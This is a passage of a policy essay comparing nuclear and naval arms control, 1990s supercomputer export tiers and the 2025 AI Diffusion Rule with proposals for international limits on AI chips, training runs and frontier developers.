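The treaty relies on suppliers to restrict what countries outside it can obtain. Members may not export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-weapon state without IAEA safeguards. After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten those rules. In 2008 the group exempted India. A country can therefore gain some of the advantages of an official nuclear-weapon state without becoming one, if the group's members consider it important enough.

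### Two parties and a growing third

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Missiles with the same ranges remained legal on ships and aircraft, so both sides kept weapons that could reach similar targets.

No other country had to give up such missiles, and China built many. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The United States left in August 2019. Its legal justification was that a Russian missile broke the range limit, which Russia denied, but American officials had also complained for years that the treaty limited what they could do against China.

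New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Warheads in storage did not count, and each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The Miller Center's *Can the future of arms control be found in its past?* notes that the two countries extended the treaty by five years without conditions in 2021, although some experts had wanted a shorter, conditional extension. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

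The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and no successor was ready. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Since the treaty expired, neither country has had a binding limit on its long-range nuclear weapons or a treaty right to inspect the other's.

American critics of New START argued that limiting two countries made no sense when three had large arsenals. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 by mid-2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. If the United States has to deter Russia and China together, it could have 1,550 warheads under the treaty against their combined 2,550.

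The argument supports adding a limit on China more than it supports giving up the one on Russia. Without the treaty, the United States and Russia may both build more weapons, and China is no more limited than before. Whether 1,550 warheads are enough also depends on how many would survive an attack, and matching two rivals' combined arsenals is only one way to judge what is enough.

China has refused to join while its arsenal is so much smaller, and it is hard to see what limit it would accept. A limit of 1,550 would let it more than double its stockpile. If it froze at 600, the ratio would be about 5:5:1.9, close to what France and Italy had in 1922 (although this compares China's whole stockpile with the others' deployed warheads). China would object to that ratio for the same reason Japan objected to its own in 1934.

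### Speed limits for computers

The United States restricted exports of fast computers for decades because weapons designers use them to simulate explosions. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while a few states, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and computers at or above a certain speed needed a licence for export there. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

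| Announced | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Most of the rise came at the end, because the government kept finding that ordinary business machines were about to exceed it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that the US government classed it as a weapon.

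The first problems came from having separate limits for civilian and military buyers. The seller had to know which kind of buyer it was dealing with, and in 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without the licence it needed. Congress responded by requiring sellers to give notice before exporting faster machines to tier 3. It also required a 180-day wait before each increase in the limits, which in this market was long enough for the new limit to be out of date by the time it took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

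A bigger problem was that buyers could link many slower machines into one fast one. No limit on single computers could prevent this, and in 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure. The controls had held back the fastest machines for some years, but they worked only while computers useful for weapons were unusual.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration used country tiers again in the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. Every other country, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, with ways to get more. A cloud company with approved security could build outside the quotas but could keep no more than 7 percent of its AI computing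 in any one of these countries.

The rule also required a licence to export the parameters, or weights, of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies from the allied countries. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one were exempt.

This last exemption was an unusual relative line. In the 1990s, officials had to notice that a computer had become common and then write a new limit. Under this exemption, each stronger open release would have immediately freed the closed models below it from control. There is little point in keeping a model from a country that can download a better one, but the exemption would have let developers of open models decide how much the rule covered. A Chinese company could have freed American closed models from control by publishing a stronger open model of its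 own. Officials would also have had to agree on how to compare two models' power.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how the exemption would have worked. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. That week the president announced plans for large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the rule's middle tier. Deals like these avoid a published ranking, but they make each country's access depend on who is negotiating.

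### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes making a country's access to chips depend on how it regulates AI. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and check that states apply them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply. This copies the NPT's rule that nuclear exporters may supply only states with IAEA safeguards.

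The proposal omits the NPT's cut-off date, the part of the treaty that India objects to most. A state's position would depend on its present conduct, so a country that failed the standard could change its rules and be let back in. Belfield still expects critics to call the agreement an unfair divide between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He gives Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of buyers that might object.

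China would be a harder case. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, partly because of fears of espionage. He points out that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which present export controls do not. But China would have to satisfy inspectors from an agency it did not belong to, and Japan's experience suggests that a great power would not accept that for long.

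His best argument is about supply. Each item of sensitive equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. A registry of chips could start with reports from six firms. Advanced AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They fall behind within a few years, so a country could not simply stockpile them and then leave the agreement, as it could with plutonium.

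Belfield says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary. At the time, he expected the largest run to reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, this has at least partly happened, and older chips will stay useful for longer than Belfield assumed. Linked desktop computers similarly weakened the 1990s limits on computer speed. Still, a state without any advanced chips would be at a severe disadvantage, since it would also need them to run its models for large numbers of users.

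### What carries over to companies and software

India's complaint applies to few of today's AI laws. The NPT gives a small group of countries a privilege, whereas SB 53 creates extra work for the companies it covers, so start-ups have no reason to resent being left out. Start-ups would have a reason under a licensing scheme, or under a cap that exempted existing models, like the one in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty.

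The cruisers are a closer parallel. A limit on one quantity shifts effort to whatever it leaves out. A navy needed years to design and build a cruiser, but a developer that reached a limit on pretraining loss could assign the same chips to reinforcement learning the next day. The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to cruisers. If AI companies took even one year to extend a shared limit, it would be useless for most of the time it was in force.

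The quarrel over ratios also matters for the choice between the two plans that Amodei and Pachocki put forward. If every developer waits 90 days before using a new model for research, the leader stays ahead by about as much as before, so a wait protects the existing order much as the 5:5:3 ratio did. A single limit on loss works like the common upper limit that Japan wanted. If the limit were 0.70, a company at 0.76 would have to stop when it reached 0.70, while a company at 0.82 could catch up. Companies that are behind should therefore prefer the limit, and leaders should prefer the wait. Any agreement may need to compensate the side that loses, as the concession on island bases compensated Japan in 1922.

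A company cannot withdraw from a statute as Japan withdrew from its treaty. It can go to court, lobby or move abroad, but it stays covered in the meantime. Where one government has authority over all the main rivals, this is a strong reason to prefer a law to a pact. No government has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so a limit on both would again face the problem of withdrawal.

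For agreements that do depend on rivals, Article 25 is a better model than the promises in the companies' own safety policies. It required a party to give notice, state a reason, depart from the limit no more than necessary and seek a new common limit. But its three months of consultation would be too long. At the recent rate in the METR analysis, log-perplexity falls by about 0.04 in three months, most of the way from 0.76 to 0.70. The leader on the Epoch index would probably change in that time too.

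It would also be harder to prove that a rival had exceeded a limit on AI. Three governments with spies and naval attachés could not establish the size of a battleship in a Japanese dockyard, and a training run looks from outside like any other use of a data centre. Hull treated refusal to disclose as grounds for release from the limit. AI companies could write that rule into an agreement openly, so that if a rival shut out inspectors, the others could assume it had exceeded the limit. But a company that wanted to escape the limit could ask for information it knew its rival would never hand over.

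China took about 60 years to go from its first nuclear test to 600 warheads, and a limit on only two countries was tolerable for much of that time. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI developers are six or seven months behind American ones. A limit that leaves them out would almost at once face the problem New START had with China, unless Chinese progress depends on American models as heavily as ChinaTalk assumes.

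Software also differs from every weapon in these treaties because it can be copied. The Washington treaty forbade its members to transfer warships to foreign navies, and a navy that sold a ship no longer had it. A developer that sells or leaks its weights, or has them stolen, still has a copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and subtract one from the total, but inspectors who watched a company delete a model would not learn whether other copies existed. Arms control methods are therefore more useful for limiting chips and future training runs, since chips are objects in buildings and a large run takes weeks, than for limiting possession of a finished model, which fits on a few hard drives.
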